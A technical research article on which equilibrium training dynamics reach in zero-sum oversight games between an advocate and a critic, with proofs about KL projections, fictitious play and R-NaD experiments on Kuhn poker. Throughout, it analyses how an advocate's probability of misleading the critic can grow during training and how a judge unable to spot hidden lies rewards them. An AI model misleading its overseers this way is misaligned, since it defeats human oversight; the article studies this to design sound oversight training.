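Starting a dishonest action at a tiny probability doesn't keep it tiny either. Chen and colleagues study a related learning rule, optimistic multiplicative weights, in games where every action belongs to some equilibrium. They find that an action's probability can grow exponentially from an exponentially small value. The same happens in the toy game. While misleading is very rare, the critic has almost no reason to start checking, and the odds of misleading grow by a steady factor at every replacement. By the time the critic reacts, misleading is common. If τ is large enough, an advocate who starts honest with probability 0.999999 against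 a critic who checks half the time ends up honest only about half the time.

### What happens if the reference rules dishonesty out

An advocate who starts with honesty of exactly 1 stays at 1, so the limit honesty jumps from about one half to 1 when the first reference goes from almost fully honest to fully honest.

This keeps the advocate honest, but the players now settle on an equilibrium of a smaller game, in which the advocate can't mislead. In the toy game, an honest advocate gets 0 whether the critic checks or skims, so the critic has no reason to change and goes on skimming half the time. The final pair is not an equilibrium of the full game, because an advocate who could mislead would earn 0.5 against this critic.

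How much goes wrong depends on whether the full game has an equilibrium in which the advocate uses only the allowed actions. If it does, as here, the smaller game has the same value as the full game. The advocate's final policy guarantees that value, so it is also an equilibrium policy of the full game, and only the critic's policy can fail to be one. If it doesn't, the restriction also hurts the advocate, because no mixture of the allowed actions guarantees the full game's value.

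### Fictitious play offers no such guarantee

Fictitious play is an older way for two players to learn a game. In each round, each player chooses a best reply to the opponent's record, meaning the share of past rounds in which the opponent chose each action. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that these records approach the Nash set in zero-sum games. Fictitious play has no reference policy and so no penalty for leaving one.

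In the toy game, fictitious play erases an honest start completely. Suppose the advocate's record begins with nine honest rounds out of ten and the critic's with five skims out of ten. Misleading is the better reply to any record that includes a skim, and the critic's early skims stay in its record, so the advocate misleads in every round. After ninety rounds, the honest share of the advocate's record has dropped from 0.9 to 0.09, and it keeps falling towards zero. This happens because any payoff lead decides the choice in fictitious play. The advocate in the chain has the same small incentive to mislead, but there a lead of ℓ only multiplies the odds of misleading by exp(ℓ/τ).

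In other games the record never settles. Moon (2026), in *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point*, gives an example with two rows and three columns. With the rows labelled as an advocate's honest and misleading answers, the payoffs are:

| | Reply A | Reply B | Reply C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advocate is honest | 1 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Advocate misleads | 0 | 1 | 1/4 |

In equilibrium the critic always gives reply C, and the advocate can be honest with any probability from 1/4 to 3/4. Suppose the advocate's share of honest answers so far is inside that range and its past payoffs favour honesty. The critic gives reply C, which gives both answers the same payoff, so honesty stays ahead and the advocate keeps choosing it. Once the honest share passes 3/4, the critic's best reply becomes reply B, which rewards only misleading answers, so misleading eventually takes the lead and the share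 falls again. In Moon's simulation of 10,000 rounds, the share was still swinging between 1/4 and 3/4 at the end. The swings also get longer, because moving the share from 1/4 to 3/4 takes twice as many new rounds as have already been played.

Moon proves that no tie-breaking rule can prevent this if three conditions hold: neither player has a strictly dominated action, every equilibrium policy of the player in question uses all its actions, and those policies fill a region of positive size (an interval in the two-action case). The player's record must also start outside that region, and an empty record counts as outside. The toy game doesn't meet the second condition, because complete honesty is an equilibrium policy there. In Moon's game, the honesty of an advocate trained by fictitious play depends on the round in which training stops. The chain of reference replacements instead converges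 to a single value between 1/4 and 3/4 from any start with full support.

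## Which equilibrium does the chain reach?

The bounds in the previous section place the advocate's final honesty in the toy game between 0.45 and 0.95. The exact value depends on whether the critic abandons any replies. If every reply belongs to some equilibrium, the chain converges to the KL projection of the first reference, which is the equilibrium policy closest to that reference. If the critic abandons some replies, the payoffs that the advocate earned against them shift the limit from the projection towards the behaviour that earned those payoffs.

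### When every reply belongs to an equilibrium

Suppose the critic has an equilibrium policy y* with full support. Let v be the value of the game and x any equilibrium policy for the advocate. Because x guarantees at least v, its payoff (Aᵀx)ⱼ is at least v against every reply j. Because x and y* form an equilibrium, the average of these payoffs, weighted by y*, is exactly v. The weights are all positive, so x must earn exactly v against every reply, including replies the critic plays by mistake. Anagnostides and Penna (2020), in *Solving Zero-Sum Games through Alternating Projections*, use this property to describe the whole Nash set. When both players have full-support equilibrium policies, the equilibria are exactly the pairs for which Aᵀx and Ay equal v in every entry.

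The projection result follows in three steps.

1. Let p and q be two equilibrium policies of the advocate. They earn the same against every policy the critic plays along the chain, so (p − q)ᵀA y(k) = 0 for every k.

2. The change in log x from the start of the chain is the sum of the payoffs A y(k), divided by τ, plus a constant. Therefore

   Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ) log(xᵢ(K)/xᵢ(0)) = 0

   after any number of replacements K. In geometric terms, the chain moves log x only at right angles to the Nash set.

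3. The limit x(∞) is itself an equilibrium policy and gives positive probability to every action that some equilibrium uses. The equation therefore survives in the limit, and q can be x(∞). The last sum in the three-point identity is then zero, which leaves

   KL(p‖x(0)) = KL(p‖x(∞)) + KL(x(∞)‖x(0))

The first term on the right is zero when p is x(∞) and positive for every other equilibrium policy. So x(∞) is the equilibrium policy with the smallest divergence from the first reference, which makes it the KL projection.

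τ and the critic's first reference affect the path and speed of convergence, but not the policy the advocate reaches. Each player's limit is the projection if its opponent has a full-support equilibrium policy, whether or not the player has one itself.

A slightly larger game shows the theorem at work. The advocate can be honest or use one of two tricks, and the critic has time to look for only one of them:

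| | Critic looks for trick A | Critic looks for trick B |
|---|---|---|
| Advocate is honest | 0 | 0 |
| Advocate uses trick A | −1 | 1 |
| Advocate uses trick B | 1 | −1 |

In equilibrium the critic looks for each trick half the time, since otherwise the advocate would gain by using the trick the critic looks for less often. The advocate can be honest with any probability, as long as it uses the two tricks equally often. If h, a and b are the probabilities of honesty, trick A and trick B, then the ratio h/√(ab) stays the same after every replacement, because honesty always has a payoff of 0 and the two tricks have opposite payoffs against any given critic.

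If the advocate starts with h = 0.90, a = 0.09 and b = 0.01, the ratio h/√(ab) is 30. At the limit a and b are equal, so h is 30 times each of them, and the advocate's honesty rises from 0.90 to 30/32, or about 0.94. It rises because the two tricks start out uneven, and evening them out at a fixed √(ab) lowers their total. The limit is the same for every τ and every full-support start for the critic. If the critic starts by looking for trick A 99% of the time, the floor from the previous section guarantees an honesty of only 0.18, but the limit is still about 0.94.

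The projection does not always favour honesty, though. If the labels are swapped, the advocate has two honest arguments, which the critic must guess between, and one misleading answer that always earns 0. When the honest arguments start at 0.81 and 0.09 and the misleading answer at 0.10, total honesty falls from 0.90 to 0.84. The projection keeps the limit as close as possible to the whole first reference, regardless of how much of that reference is honest.

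### The same result for optimistic multiplicative weights

Chen and colleagues prove a matching result for a learning rule that never solves a regularized game. They study preference games, in which two models answer the same prompt and a judge picks the better answer. Each entry of the payoff matrix P is the probability that one answer beats another, minus one half. The game is symmetric, so a single policy π can play against itself, and its value is 0.

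Ordinary multiplicative weights multiplies each action's probability by the exponential of its payoff times a learning rate η. In zero-sum games this tends to cycle. The optimistic version adds a forecast. It keeps a base policy π̂ and does two things in each round t:

1. It computes the policy to play, π(t) ∝ π̂(t) · exp(η P π(t−1)), on the guess that the opponent will do what it did last round.
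2. It updates the base policy with the payoffs that were actually available, π̂(t+1) ∝ π̂(t) · exp(η P π(t)).

The second line closely resembles a reference replacement, with η in place of 1/τ. But the chain computes payoffs against the opponent's new reference, which requires solving an equation, while the optimistic rule uses a policy it has already calculated.

Chen and colleagues assume that some equilibrium uses every action. Every equilibrium π* then earns 0 against every opponent. When the base policy changes, the divergence KL(π*‖π̂) changes by −η times the payoff of π* against π(t), plus a rescaling constant that is the same for every π*. Since the payoff is zero, the divergence changes by the same amount for every equilibrium, and the closest one stays closest. This gives their second lemma, that the KL projection of the base policy onto the Nash set never changes during training.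 They then remark that if the policies converge, they must converge to that projection, so the limit can be computed before training begins.

The "if" in that remark matters because, as *On the Convergence of Alternating Regret Matching Algorithms* (2026) notes, a policy pair can get ever closer to the Nash set without settling on any one member of it. Chen and colleagues rule this out with a separate theorem, which shows that when η is less than half the reciprocal of the largest payoff, the divergence from the projection to the base policy eventually shrinks exponentially. The proof is better evidence of which equilibrium is reached than their experiments, which compare algorithms by the duality gap, the total that best-responding opponents could gain. The duality gap is zero at every equilibrium, so it cannot show which one a run has reached.

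Earlier work mostly avoided the question by assuming a unique equilibrium. *Forward Looking Best-Response Multiplicative Weights Update Methods for Bilinear Zero-sum Games* (2021) justifies this by arguing that games with several equilibria have measure zero, meaning that payoffs drawn at random from a continuous range would almost never produce one. This holds for random payoffs, but people design the payoffs of an oversight game, and a judge that cannot tell an honest answer from a well-hidden lie will systematically create a tie by giving both the same reward. Chen and colleagues, by contrast, say that preference games typically have infinitely many equilibria.

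A similar law holds for straight-line distance. Anagnostides and Penna study optimistic gradient descent/ascent in games where each player may choose any vector of real numbers, with no requirement that the entries be positive or sum to 1. They prove that for a small enough learning rate, the players converge to the equilibrium nearest their starting point, which is the orthogonal projection of that point onto the set of equilibria. The entries in these vectors are not probabilities, so the critic cannot abandon an action by letting its probability fall to zero.

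For ordinary games, Anagnostides and Penna describe restoring the full-support condition by deleting every action that no equilibrium uses, and repeating until no such action is left. They present this as a thought experiment, since it requires knowing the equilibria in advance, and note that it leaves the equilibria essentially unchanged. But deleting actions can change which equilibrium the chain reaches. In the toy game, the critic never skims in equilibrium. If skimming is deleted, both of the advocate's actions always earn 0, so an advocate who starts at 0.9 stays there. If skimming is available at the start, the same advocate ends at 0.517 when τ = 1.

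### What abandoned replies add

An abandoned reply is one that no equilibrium uses but that the critic still plays early in the chain. Two quantities describe its effect. For an abandoned reply j, let Cⱼ be the total probability the critic gives it over all the replacements, which the previous section showed to be finite. For any reply j, let sⱼ(x) = (Aᵀx)ⱼ − v be the amount an equilibrium policy x earns above the value of the game against that reply. If some equilibrium uses reply j, then sⱼ(x) is zero for every equilibrium policy x, by the averaging argument above, but for an abandoned reply it can be positive and can differ between equilibrium policies.

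The limit point again follows in three steps.

1. Let x be any equilibrium policy of the advocate. Over K replacements, x would have earned a total of K·v + Σⱼ Cⱼ(K)·sⱼ(x) against the critic's policies, where Cⱼ(K) is the total probability of reply j so far and the sum runs over the abandoned replies.

2. Multiplying out the updates relates log x(K) to log x(0) and the total payoffs. Averaging that relation with the weights x gives

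   KL(x‖x(K)) = KL(x‖x(0)) − Σⱼ (Cⱼ(K)/τ)·sⱼ(x) + c(K)

   where c(K) collects the terms that are the same for every x.

3. Let K grow without limit. The left-hand side becomes KL(x‖x(∞)), which is zero when x is the limit and positive for every other equilibrium policy. The right-hand side must therefore also be smallest there.

So the chain's limit is the equilibrium policy x that minimises

KL(x‖x(0)) − Σⱼ (Cⱼ/τ)·sⱼ(x)

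The first part measures distance from the first reference, and minimising it alone would give the KL projection. The second part, the path term, favours equilibrium policies that would have done well against the critic's early mistakes, even though the critic no longer makes them. When the critic has a full-support equilibrium policy, there are no abandoned replies, so the sum is empty and the limit is exactly the KL projection.

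Since sⱼ(x) is a weighted average of the payoffs in column j, minus a constant, the whole expression is also a KL divergence, up to a constant, from an altered reference:

x̃ᵢ ∝ xᵢ(0) · exp(Σⱼ Cⱼ Aᵢⱼ/τ)

The chain still projects, but it projects a reference in which every action has already been credited with its winnings against abandoned replies.

The totals Cⱼ in the formula depend on the whole path, so we usually can't calculate the limit without running the chain. We can, however, know the direction of the bias and a cap on its size in advance. Applying the previous section's inequality to the equilibrium (x, y*) shows that the path term of x is at most KL(x‖x(0)) + KL(y*‖y(0)) for any τ.

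An abandoned reply does not shift the limit if every equilibrium policy scores the same against it. Suppose the critic can also submit gibberish, and the judge then gives the advocate a full point whatever the advocate said. Honest and misleading advocates score equally, so sⱼ(x) is constant and the minimum stays in the same place. This matters for language models because their critics can produce an enormous number of useless replies, and only those against which some of the advocate's equilibrium policies score higher than others can shift the limit.

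### The toy game, worked through

In the toy game every advocate policy is an equilibrium policy, so the KL projection of any first reference is that reference itself. An advocate who starts at 0.9 should therefore end at 0.9 if the projection rule held. The critic's only abandoned reply is skimming, against which the advocate earns 1 for misleading and 0 for honesty. With h for the advocate's honesty, sⱼ(x) is simply 1 − h, and the limit minimises

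h log(h/0.9) + (1 − h) log((1 − h)/0.1) − (C/τ)(1 − h)

Setting the derivative to zero gives

log((1 − h)/h) = log(1/9) + C/τ

The log-odds of misleading keep their full starting value, and the critic's total skimming adds C/τ to it. The figures below are numerical solutions of the chain for different values of τ. In every case, the advocate starts at 0.9 and the critic starts by checking half the time.

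| τ | Total skimming C | C/τ | Final honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.00004 | 0.004 | 0.900 |
| 0.1 | 0.106 | 1.06 | 0.757 |
| 1 | 2.13 | 2.13 | 0.517 |
| 10 | 23.7 | 2.37 | 0.457 |
| Very large | Grows with τ | 2.40 | 0.450 |

With τ = 0.01, the critic almost stops skimming after one replacement, before the advocate has gained any significant reward from misleading it. With τ = 10, the critic changes slowly and skims for a long time. Each skim has only a tenth of the effect it has at τ = 1, but there are about eleven times as many skims. A heavier penalty therefore keeps each replacement closer to the last one but moves the advocate farther from where it began. Raising τ to protect the honest start would have the opposite effect.

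The last row follows from the product of the advocate's honesty and the critic's checking. The previous section showed that this product rises less as τ grows, and that for very large τ it stays at its starting value of 0.45. At the end the critic checks every time, so the advocate's honesty must be 0.45.

The first reference still affects where the chain ends in this case. With the same critic and a very large τ, an advocate whose honesty starts at 0.5 ends at 0.25, compared with 0.45 for one who starts at 0.9. The path term halves each advocate's honesty because the critic began by checking half the time.

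This is also a counterexample to Leal's conjecture that the chain always ends at the KL projection of its first reference. The conjecture is exactly right when the critic has a full-support equilibrium policy, as it does in all 180 of Leal's randomly generated test games.

### When honesty profits from the critic's errors

The path term does not inherently favor dishonesty. Suppose the critic can raise either a sound objection or a careless one. An honest advocate can rebut the careless objection and win the point, but a misleading advocate can't, because a proper rebuttal would expose the lie.

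| | Sound objection | Careless objection |
|---|---|---|
| Advocate is honest | 0 | 1 |
| Advocate misleads | 0 | 0 |

The critic stops making careless objections, and the advocate's early wins against them all make honesty more likely. For very large τ, the product that stays constant is now the probability of misleading times the probability of a sound objection. If these start at 0.1 and 0.5, the probability of misleading ends at 0.05 and that of honesty at 0.95. At τ = 1, the probability of honesty ends at 0.94. A smaller τ would move the limit back towards 0.90, so a heavy penalty makes honesty more likely here.

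In general, suppose honesty and misleading earn the same against every reply that the critic keeps, and the critic abandons one reply against which honesty earns α and misleading earns β. The log-odds of misleading then shift by (β − α)·C/τ, so the shift favours whichever behaviour earns more against the abandoned reply. A critic that begins by letting lies through therefore biases the limit towards lying, while one that begins with objections only an honest advocate can answer biases it towards honesty.

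An "error" here is a reply that loses the critic points under the judge's actual decisions, and these are the replies the critic abandons. A false objection to a true answer is an error only if the judge recognizes that it is false. If the judge believes it, the critic may keep using it in equilibrium. The payoffs then penalize honesty, and the equilibria themselves may be dishonest.

When the critic abandons several replies, they can have opposite effects on the advocate's odds. In Moon's game from the previous section, the critic abandons reply A, which rewards honesty, and reply B, which rewards misleading. The two path terms partly cancel, so the change in the advocate's odds depends only on the difference between the critic's total use of A and its total use of B. If the advocate's honesty starts at 0.9, the critic must use B more than A over the whole chain, because honesty is at most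 0.75 in every equilibrium of that game.

### A fixed reference with a vanishing penalty

Another way to reach an equilibrium is to keep the original references fixed and weaken the penalty. This procedure solves the regularized game once for each penalty weight μ, then lets μ fall to zero. It always selects the exact KL projection, whether or not the critic abandons any replies. Leal states this rule, which has a short proof.

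1. Let z(μ) be the regularized fixed point at weight μ and z(0) the pair of first references. The inequality that Yu and colleagues prove for a single replacement gives KL(z*‖z(0)) ≥ KL(z*‖z(μ)) + KL(z(μ)‖z(0)) for every equilibrium z*. Dropping the middle term leaves KL(z(μ)‖z(0)) ≤ KL(z*‖z(0)). So at every weight, the solution is at least as close to the start as any equilibrium is.

2. As μ falls, some sequence of solutions converges to a pair ẑ. At weight μ, neither player can gain more than μ times a fixed constant by deviating in the original game, because a first reference with full support keeps every KL penalty below a fixed size. In the limit neither player can gain anything, so ẑ is an equilibrium.

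3. By the first step, ẑ is at least as close to the start as every other equilibrium. Only one equilibrium can be closest, since KL is strictly convex and the Nash set is convex. All such sequences therefore have the same limit, and z(μ) converges to it.

The divergence is the sum of one term per player, and any equilibrium policy for one player forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium policy for the other. Each player therefore ends at the projection of its own first reference, regardless of the opponent's first reference.

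In the toy game this means the advocate ends at 0.9. It does not stay there the whole way, though:

| Weight μ | Advocate honest | Critic skims |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.850 | 0.463 |
| 0.2 | 0.748 | 0.221 |
| 0.1 | 0.775 | 0.096 |
| 0.05 | 0.828 | 0.031 |
| 0.01 | 0.900 | 0.00004 |

The log-odds of misleading exceed their starting value by the critic's skimming divided by μ. That ratio rises from 0.46 at μ = 1 to 1.10 at μ = 0.2, then falls sharply, because skimming falls exponentially as the penalty weakens, much faster than μ does. Each row is solved afresh from the original references, so it excludes the gains the advocate would have made against the weaker critics in the rows above, whereas in the chain the advocate's odds retain all of those gains.

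The proof's first step fails for the chain because the inequality compares each solution with the latest reference, not the original one. It therefore limits how far each replacement moves, but not the total distance from the original reference. With a very large τ, the advocate in the toy game ends at a KL divergence of 0.63 from its first reference, even though there is an equilibrium in which it stays at that reference.

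The fixed-reference theorem explains why the chain comes close to the projection when τ is small. The chain's first replacement is the fixed-reference solution at weight τ, which the theorem places close to the projection. Later replacements never increase the divergence from any equilibrium, and the projection is an equilibrium, so the chain stays close to it. As τ tends to zero, the chain's limit therefore tends to the exact projection in every zero-sum game, and the bias from abandoned replies disappears. *The Curvature Shadow* (Leal, 2026) reports that in Kuhn poker, a three-card game, the gap between the limit and the projection narrows as the penalty weakens, but it leaves the cause open.

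### Why the linear-programming result does not carry over

Iusem and colleagues report that the central path (a fixed reference with a vanishing penalty) and the proximal point method (the chain) converge to the same solution of a variational inequality. Finding the equilibria of a zero-sum game is a problem of this kind. In the toy game, however, the two procedures end at 0.9 and 0.517 when τ = 1, so the result cannot hold for every zero-sum game.

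Paramonotonicity usually fills this gap. *Inexact proximal point methods for variational inequality problems* describes it as the standard assumption in convergence proofs for methods with Bregman penalties. For a game, let F(z) = (−Ay, Aᵀx) be the payoff slopes that the two players face at the policy pair z = (x, y). The problem is paramonotone if (F(z) − F(z′)) · (z − z′) = 0 implies F(z) = F(z′).

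In a zero-sum game that product is zero for any two policy pairs, because the advocate's part and the critic's part cancel, as Yu and colleagues calculate in their proof. Paramonotonicity would therefore require the slopes to be the same everywhere, which happens only if every entry of the payoff matrix is the same, so no nontrivial game satisfies it. A single agent with a fixed reward does satisfy paramonotonicity because its slopes never change, and in that case the chain and the vanishing penalty select the same policy.

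### The cost of a weak penalty

The two exact routes to the projection are a fixed reference with μ falling to zero and a chain with a tiny τ. Both require solving games with a very weak penalty. Learning algorithms have trouble with such games because the penalty is what keeps the players from cycling. According to Yu and colleagues, magnetic mirror descent is guaranteed to converge only if the penalty weight is large enough relative to the learning rate, so the learning rate has to fall along with the weight.

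Yu and colleagues tested Kuhn poker while steadily lowering the weight from 0.2 or 0.4 to 0.001, with payoffs estimated from sampled games rather than calculated exactly. The policies became harder to exploit at first, but deteriorated and eventually diverged as the weight became small. Lowering the learning rate to zero at the same time slowed training but did not prevent the divergence. Leal found that exact calculations on the same game also cycled when the weight was fixed below about 0.2, so sampling noise is not the only obstacle.

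The choice of τ therefore involves a trade-off when the critic has replies it must abandon. A large τ makes each regularized game easy to solve, but the advocate keeps more of the gains it made against a weak critic. The limit is closer to the projection when τ is small, if the algorithm reaches it. Training the critic first partly avoids this trade-off, because it raises the lower bound on the advocate's honesty for every τ.

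## What have experiments on solvable games found?

In June 2026 Leal ran R-NaD and several other algorithms on six small zero-sum games. Each game has a family of equilibria with a known formula. The program computed payoffs exactly instead of estimating them from sampled play, so Leal could compare the point where each run ended with the formula to about three decimal places.

### Starting from a uniform reference

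Most of these runs began with a uniform reference. The KL projection then has a simple description in terms of entropy, H(p) = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, which is larger the more evenly p spreads its probability. With n actions and a uniform policy u,

KL(p‖u) = log n − H(p)

The equilibrium closest to the uniform policy is therefore the one with the highest entropy. Chen and colleagues note the same consequence for optimistic multiplicative weights.

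One of the six games adds a safe row to a lopsided version of matching pennies:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 3 | −1 |
| Row 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Safe row | 1/3 | 1/3 |

In equilibrium, the column player picks column 1 a third of the time, and the row player can play the three rows with probabilities c, 2c and 1 − 3c, for any c from 0 to 1/3. Increasing c changes these three probabilities in the proportion 1 : 2 : −3, so by the projection theorem the chain preserves the quantity x₁x₂²/x₃³. This quantity is 1 at a uniform start, so the limit satisfies c · (2c)² = (1 − 3c)³. The solution is c = 0.218, the value R-NaD reached.

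The table gives the probability of one chosen action in each game, except in the game with two safe rows, where it gives the combined probability of both. CFR+ and fictitious play have no reference policy.

| Game | Maximum entropy | R-NaD | CFR+ | Fictitious play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pennies, one safe row | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.000 |
| Pennies, two safe rows | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.000 |
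| Pennies, duplicated column | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.504 |
| Lopsided pennies, one safe row | 0.218 | 0.218 | 0.275 | 0.332 |
| Lopsided pennies, two-dimensional Nash set | 0.161 | 0.162 | 0.246 | 0.332 |
| Kuhn poker | 0.201 | 0.180 | 0.068 | 0.203 |

*Solving Large Imperfect Information Games Using CFR+* (Tammelin, 2014) introduced CFR+, a standard poker algorithm. At each decision, CFR+ keeps a running total of regret for every action, which is how much more that action would have earned than the policy did. It plays actions in proportion to their positive totals. According to *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021), it differs from the original CFR in resetting negative totals to zero, updating the players in turn, and giving later rounds more weight in the average policy it outputs.

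Leal then generated 180 random matrix games, each with a two-by-two core and one to three safe rows. R-NaD and CFR+ both converged on 162 of them. In all 162, R-NaD reached the maximum-entropy equilibrium, with a median error of 0.0002 and a maximum of 0.0006. CFR+ ended at a lower entropy in 94% of the 162. More training didn't help CFR+ in the lopsided game above, where raising the iterations from 2,000 to 200,000 moved it from 0.272 to 0.283, further from 0.218.

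The projection theorem covers all 180 games and determines their answers in advance, so R-NaD's perfect score is less informative than it looks. It is still a good check on the code and on whether R-NaD solves its steps accurately enough.

Experiments that start from a uniform reference also cannot show whether the first reference has a lasting influence. If it decides the limit, the chain should end at the equilibrium closest to uniform. The chain should end at the same equilibrium if repeated replacement erases the first reference's influence and leaves the most evenly spread equilibrium. The two hypotheses predict different limits only when the first reference is not uniform.

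### Biasing the reference in Kuhn poker

Leal ran that test in Kuhn poker, a two-player game with a Jack, a Queen and a King. Each player puts in one chip and receives one card. The first player can check or bet one more chip. If the first player bets, the second can call by matching the bet, or fold and lose the chip already put in. If the first player checks, the second can also check, or can bet, and then the first player must call or fold. If nobody folds, the higher card wins.

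A bet with the Jack is a bluff, since it can only win if the opponent folds. The first player has an equilibrium policy for every bluff rate c between 0 and 1/3. In each policy, the player bets a Jack with probability c and a King with probability 3c. The player always checks a Queen at first, then calls with probability c + 1/3 if the opponent bets. Because the first player bets a King three times as often as a Jack, an opponent who holds a Queen and faces a bet loses one chip on average whether they call or fold. Calling wins two chips a quarter of the time and loses two otherwise. All these policies lose an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand against a perfect opponent, and the second player has only one equilibrium policy.

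The experiment varied the first reference's bias toward betting from 0.1 to 0.9 and ran R-NaD to completion each time. Every run ended at an exact equilibrium, but the final bluff rate ranged from 0.08 to 0.18. The first reference therefore affected which equilibrium the run reached, since the bluff rate would otherwise have been the same in every run.

However, as the reference's bias toward betting increased, its KL projection rose throughout, while the final bluff rate rose and then fell. The final bluff rate also varied much less than the projection, over a range of only 0.10. If the bias covers every decision and counts calling as betting, the formula for the family puts the projection below 0.05 at the cautious end and above 0.32 at the aggressive end, a difference of at least 0.27.

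When an experiment changes the starting policy and the reference together, it is unclear which one matters. In September 2026, Leal set them to different values and found that the reference determined the outcome in both runs. When the reference was the equilibrium that bluffs 30% of the time and the learner's own policy started at 5%, the run ended at a bluffing rate of 30.0%. With the two swapped, it ended at 5.0%.

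### The gap from a uniform start

Kuhn poker is also the only one of the six games in which R-NaD missed the maximum-entropy equilibrium from a uniform reference. It ended at a bluff rate of 0.180 instead of 0.201. Leal argued in July 2026 that this discrepancy is a removable side effect of the penalty, not a real tendency toward another equilibrium.

The argument starts from the shape of entropy along the family. Near its peak, at bluff rate c*, entropy falls off roughly as a parabola:

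H(c) ≈ H(c*) − ½κ(c − c*)²

Here κ is the curvature of the peak. If a policy's entropy is δ below the maximum, rearranging gives

gap = |c − c*| ≈ √(2δ/κ)

In Kuhn poker, δ is 0.00083 and κ is about 4.0, so the relation gives a gap of 0.0204, close to the measured gap of 0.0205. The entropy peak is fairly flat, so a small loss of entropy corresponds to a sizeable difference in bluffing.

Leal then repeated the run with different penalty weights:

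| Weight τ | Final bluff rate | Gap from 0.201 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.1785 | 0.0222 |
| 0.50 | 0.1802 | 0.0205 |
| 0.30 | 0.1841 | 0.0167 |
| 0.18 | 0.1893 | 0.0115 |
| 0.15 | 0.1891 | 0.0117 |
| 0.10 | 0.0031 | Policies cycle |

A weaker penalty roughly halved the gap before the dynamics became unstable. This agrees with the theory, in which the chain's bias disappears as τ tends to zero.

The square-root relation adds little to this evidence. The stable runs have a slope of 0.50 on a log-log plot of gap against δ, which the paper presents as strong support for a removable gap. But the relation holds for any equilibrium near the peak, whichever algorithm reached it, and Leal concedes in the discussion that it is a "local geometric identity". For example, CFR+ isn't heading for maximum entropy, yet the relation also fits the equilibrium where it roughly ends. That equilibrium has a bluff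 rate of 0.068 and an entropy shortfall of 0.036, for which the relation gives a gap of 0.135, and the true gap is 0.133.

The key evidence is how the gap changes with τ, and it is suggestive but incomplete. A straight line through the runs at τ = 0.25 and τ = 0.18 gives a gap of about 0.003 at zero weight. The measured gap shrinks faster as τ falls, so a limit of zero is plausible, but the instability prevents anyone from observing it directly.

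It is also unclear whether 0.201 is the right target, because it weights all twelve decision points in the game equally. The September paper instead weights each decision by how often play reaches it, which moves the projection of the uniform policy to 0.216. The gap from 0.216 is larger at every stable weight in the table.

### Does the limit always equal the KL projection?

Leal conjectured from the uniform-start results that R-NaD's limit is always the KL projection of its first reference. The paper describes this as unsurprising for matrix games, since a matrix game is a linear program and weak entropy penalties in linear programs are known to select such a projection. It describes the question as open for sequential games like Kuhn poker.

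But the conjecture fails in the toy game, which is also a matrix game. It couldn't fail in Leal's matrix games because in all of them the player with a choice of equilibria faces an opponent whose equilibrium policy has full support, and the conjecture is provable in that case.

Three further Kuhn runs from September, all with a reference that resets, show how far off the conjecture can be:

| First reference | KL projection | Final bluff rate |
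|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.216 | 0.183 |
| Equilibrium with a bluff rate of 0.10 | 0.100 | 0.107 |
| Tilted toward the safe action | 0.029 | 0.115 |

The reference that was already close to an equilibrium policy barely changed. The tilted reference ended with a bluff rate about four times the predicted rate. Leal says that such a tilt "does not map cleanly onto the selection coordinate", but this does little to explain the error.

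Leal has offered two explanations for the misses in Kuhn poker. The June paper attributes the misses from biased references to the path of intermediate references. In the July paper, Leal expects that path to be harmless from a uniform start and suggests that the gap there comes from how decisions are weighted. The effect of R-NaD's penalty at a decision depends on how often play reaches that decision, and this could pull the chain away from the maximum-entropy equilibrium. Leal calls this a hypothesis and has not isolated the mechanism.

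The path term suggests another explanation, which nobody has tested. The second player's only equilibrium policy rules out four actions that it still takes early in training. Each one gives the first player some extra winnings, and the amount depends on the bluff rate c. The amounts below follow from the rules and assume that the second player always makes the mistake:

| Second player's mistake | First player's extra chips per hand |
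|---|---|
| Folds a King to a bet | c/2 |
| Calls a bet with a Jack | c/2 |
| Checks a King after a check | (1/3 + c)/6 |
| Bets a Queen after a check | (1 − 3c)/6 |

The mistake in the last row costs the second player a chip only if the first player has checked a King and can call. The first player is dealt the King and the second player the Queen one time in six, and the first player then checks the King with probability 1 − 3c. First players who bluff less often therefore gain more from this mistake and less from the other three.

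If both players start out cautious, the second player often folds or checks a King and rarely bets a Queen, so the early winnings favour frequent bluffing and the limit should lie above the projection. If they start out aggressive, the second player's common mistakes are calling with a Jack and betting a Queen, which have opposite effects on the limit. Calling with a Jack always costs a chip. Betting a Queen against a sensible opponent costs a chip only when that opponent has a King, so the second player stops doing it more slowly. The effect of betting a Queen should therefore be larger and push the limit below the projection.

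Both predictions match the direction in which the results missed the projection. At the cautious end of the June sweep, where the projection is below 0.05, every run ended at 0.08 or higher. At the aggressive end, where it is above 0.32, every run ended at 0.18 or lower. The reference tilted toward safety also ended well above its projection. A strong enough downward effect at the aggressive end could explain why the bluff rate eventually fell, but the argument doesn't predict where the fall would begin. The exact formula for the path term covers matrix games with a penalty on whole plans. Leal's algorithm applies its penalty at each decision separately, so only the direction of the predicted effect applies to it. From a uniform start, the four mistakes are equally common at first and their effects partly cancel, so finding the net direction would take a full calculation.

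The existing experiments can't separate this explanation from Leal's, because Kuhn poker is the only game in the set with a sequence of decisions and also the only one in which the player with a choice of equilibria faces an opponent who abandons replies. The toy game has abandoned replies but no weighting of decisions, since each player makes only one, and at τ = 1 the chain still misses the projection by 0.38. Abandoned replies are therefore enough to cause a gap, though this doesn't establish that they cause the one in Kuhn poker. Running the chain on Kuhn poker written out as a matrix, with one row or column per complete plan, would remove the weighting and show how much of the gap remains.

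In the toy game, a very large τ halves the advocate's honesty even when both players start from uniform. This contradicts the June paper's expectation that starting from uniform makes the path harmless.

### How far the evidence reaches

All of these experiments come from one author, and the main ones use a lookup table that stores a separate probability for every action at every decision, not a neural network. The September paper also tests networks with fewer than a thousand parameters, still trained on exact payoffs in Kuhn poker. A small standard network ended within 0.03 of the lookup table at all nine targets. A small attention network, the type of component that language models use, also followed the reference, but its results varied more between runs.

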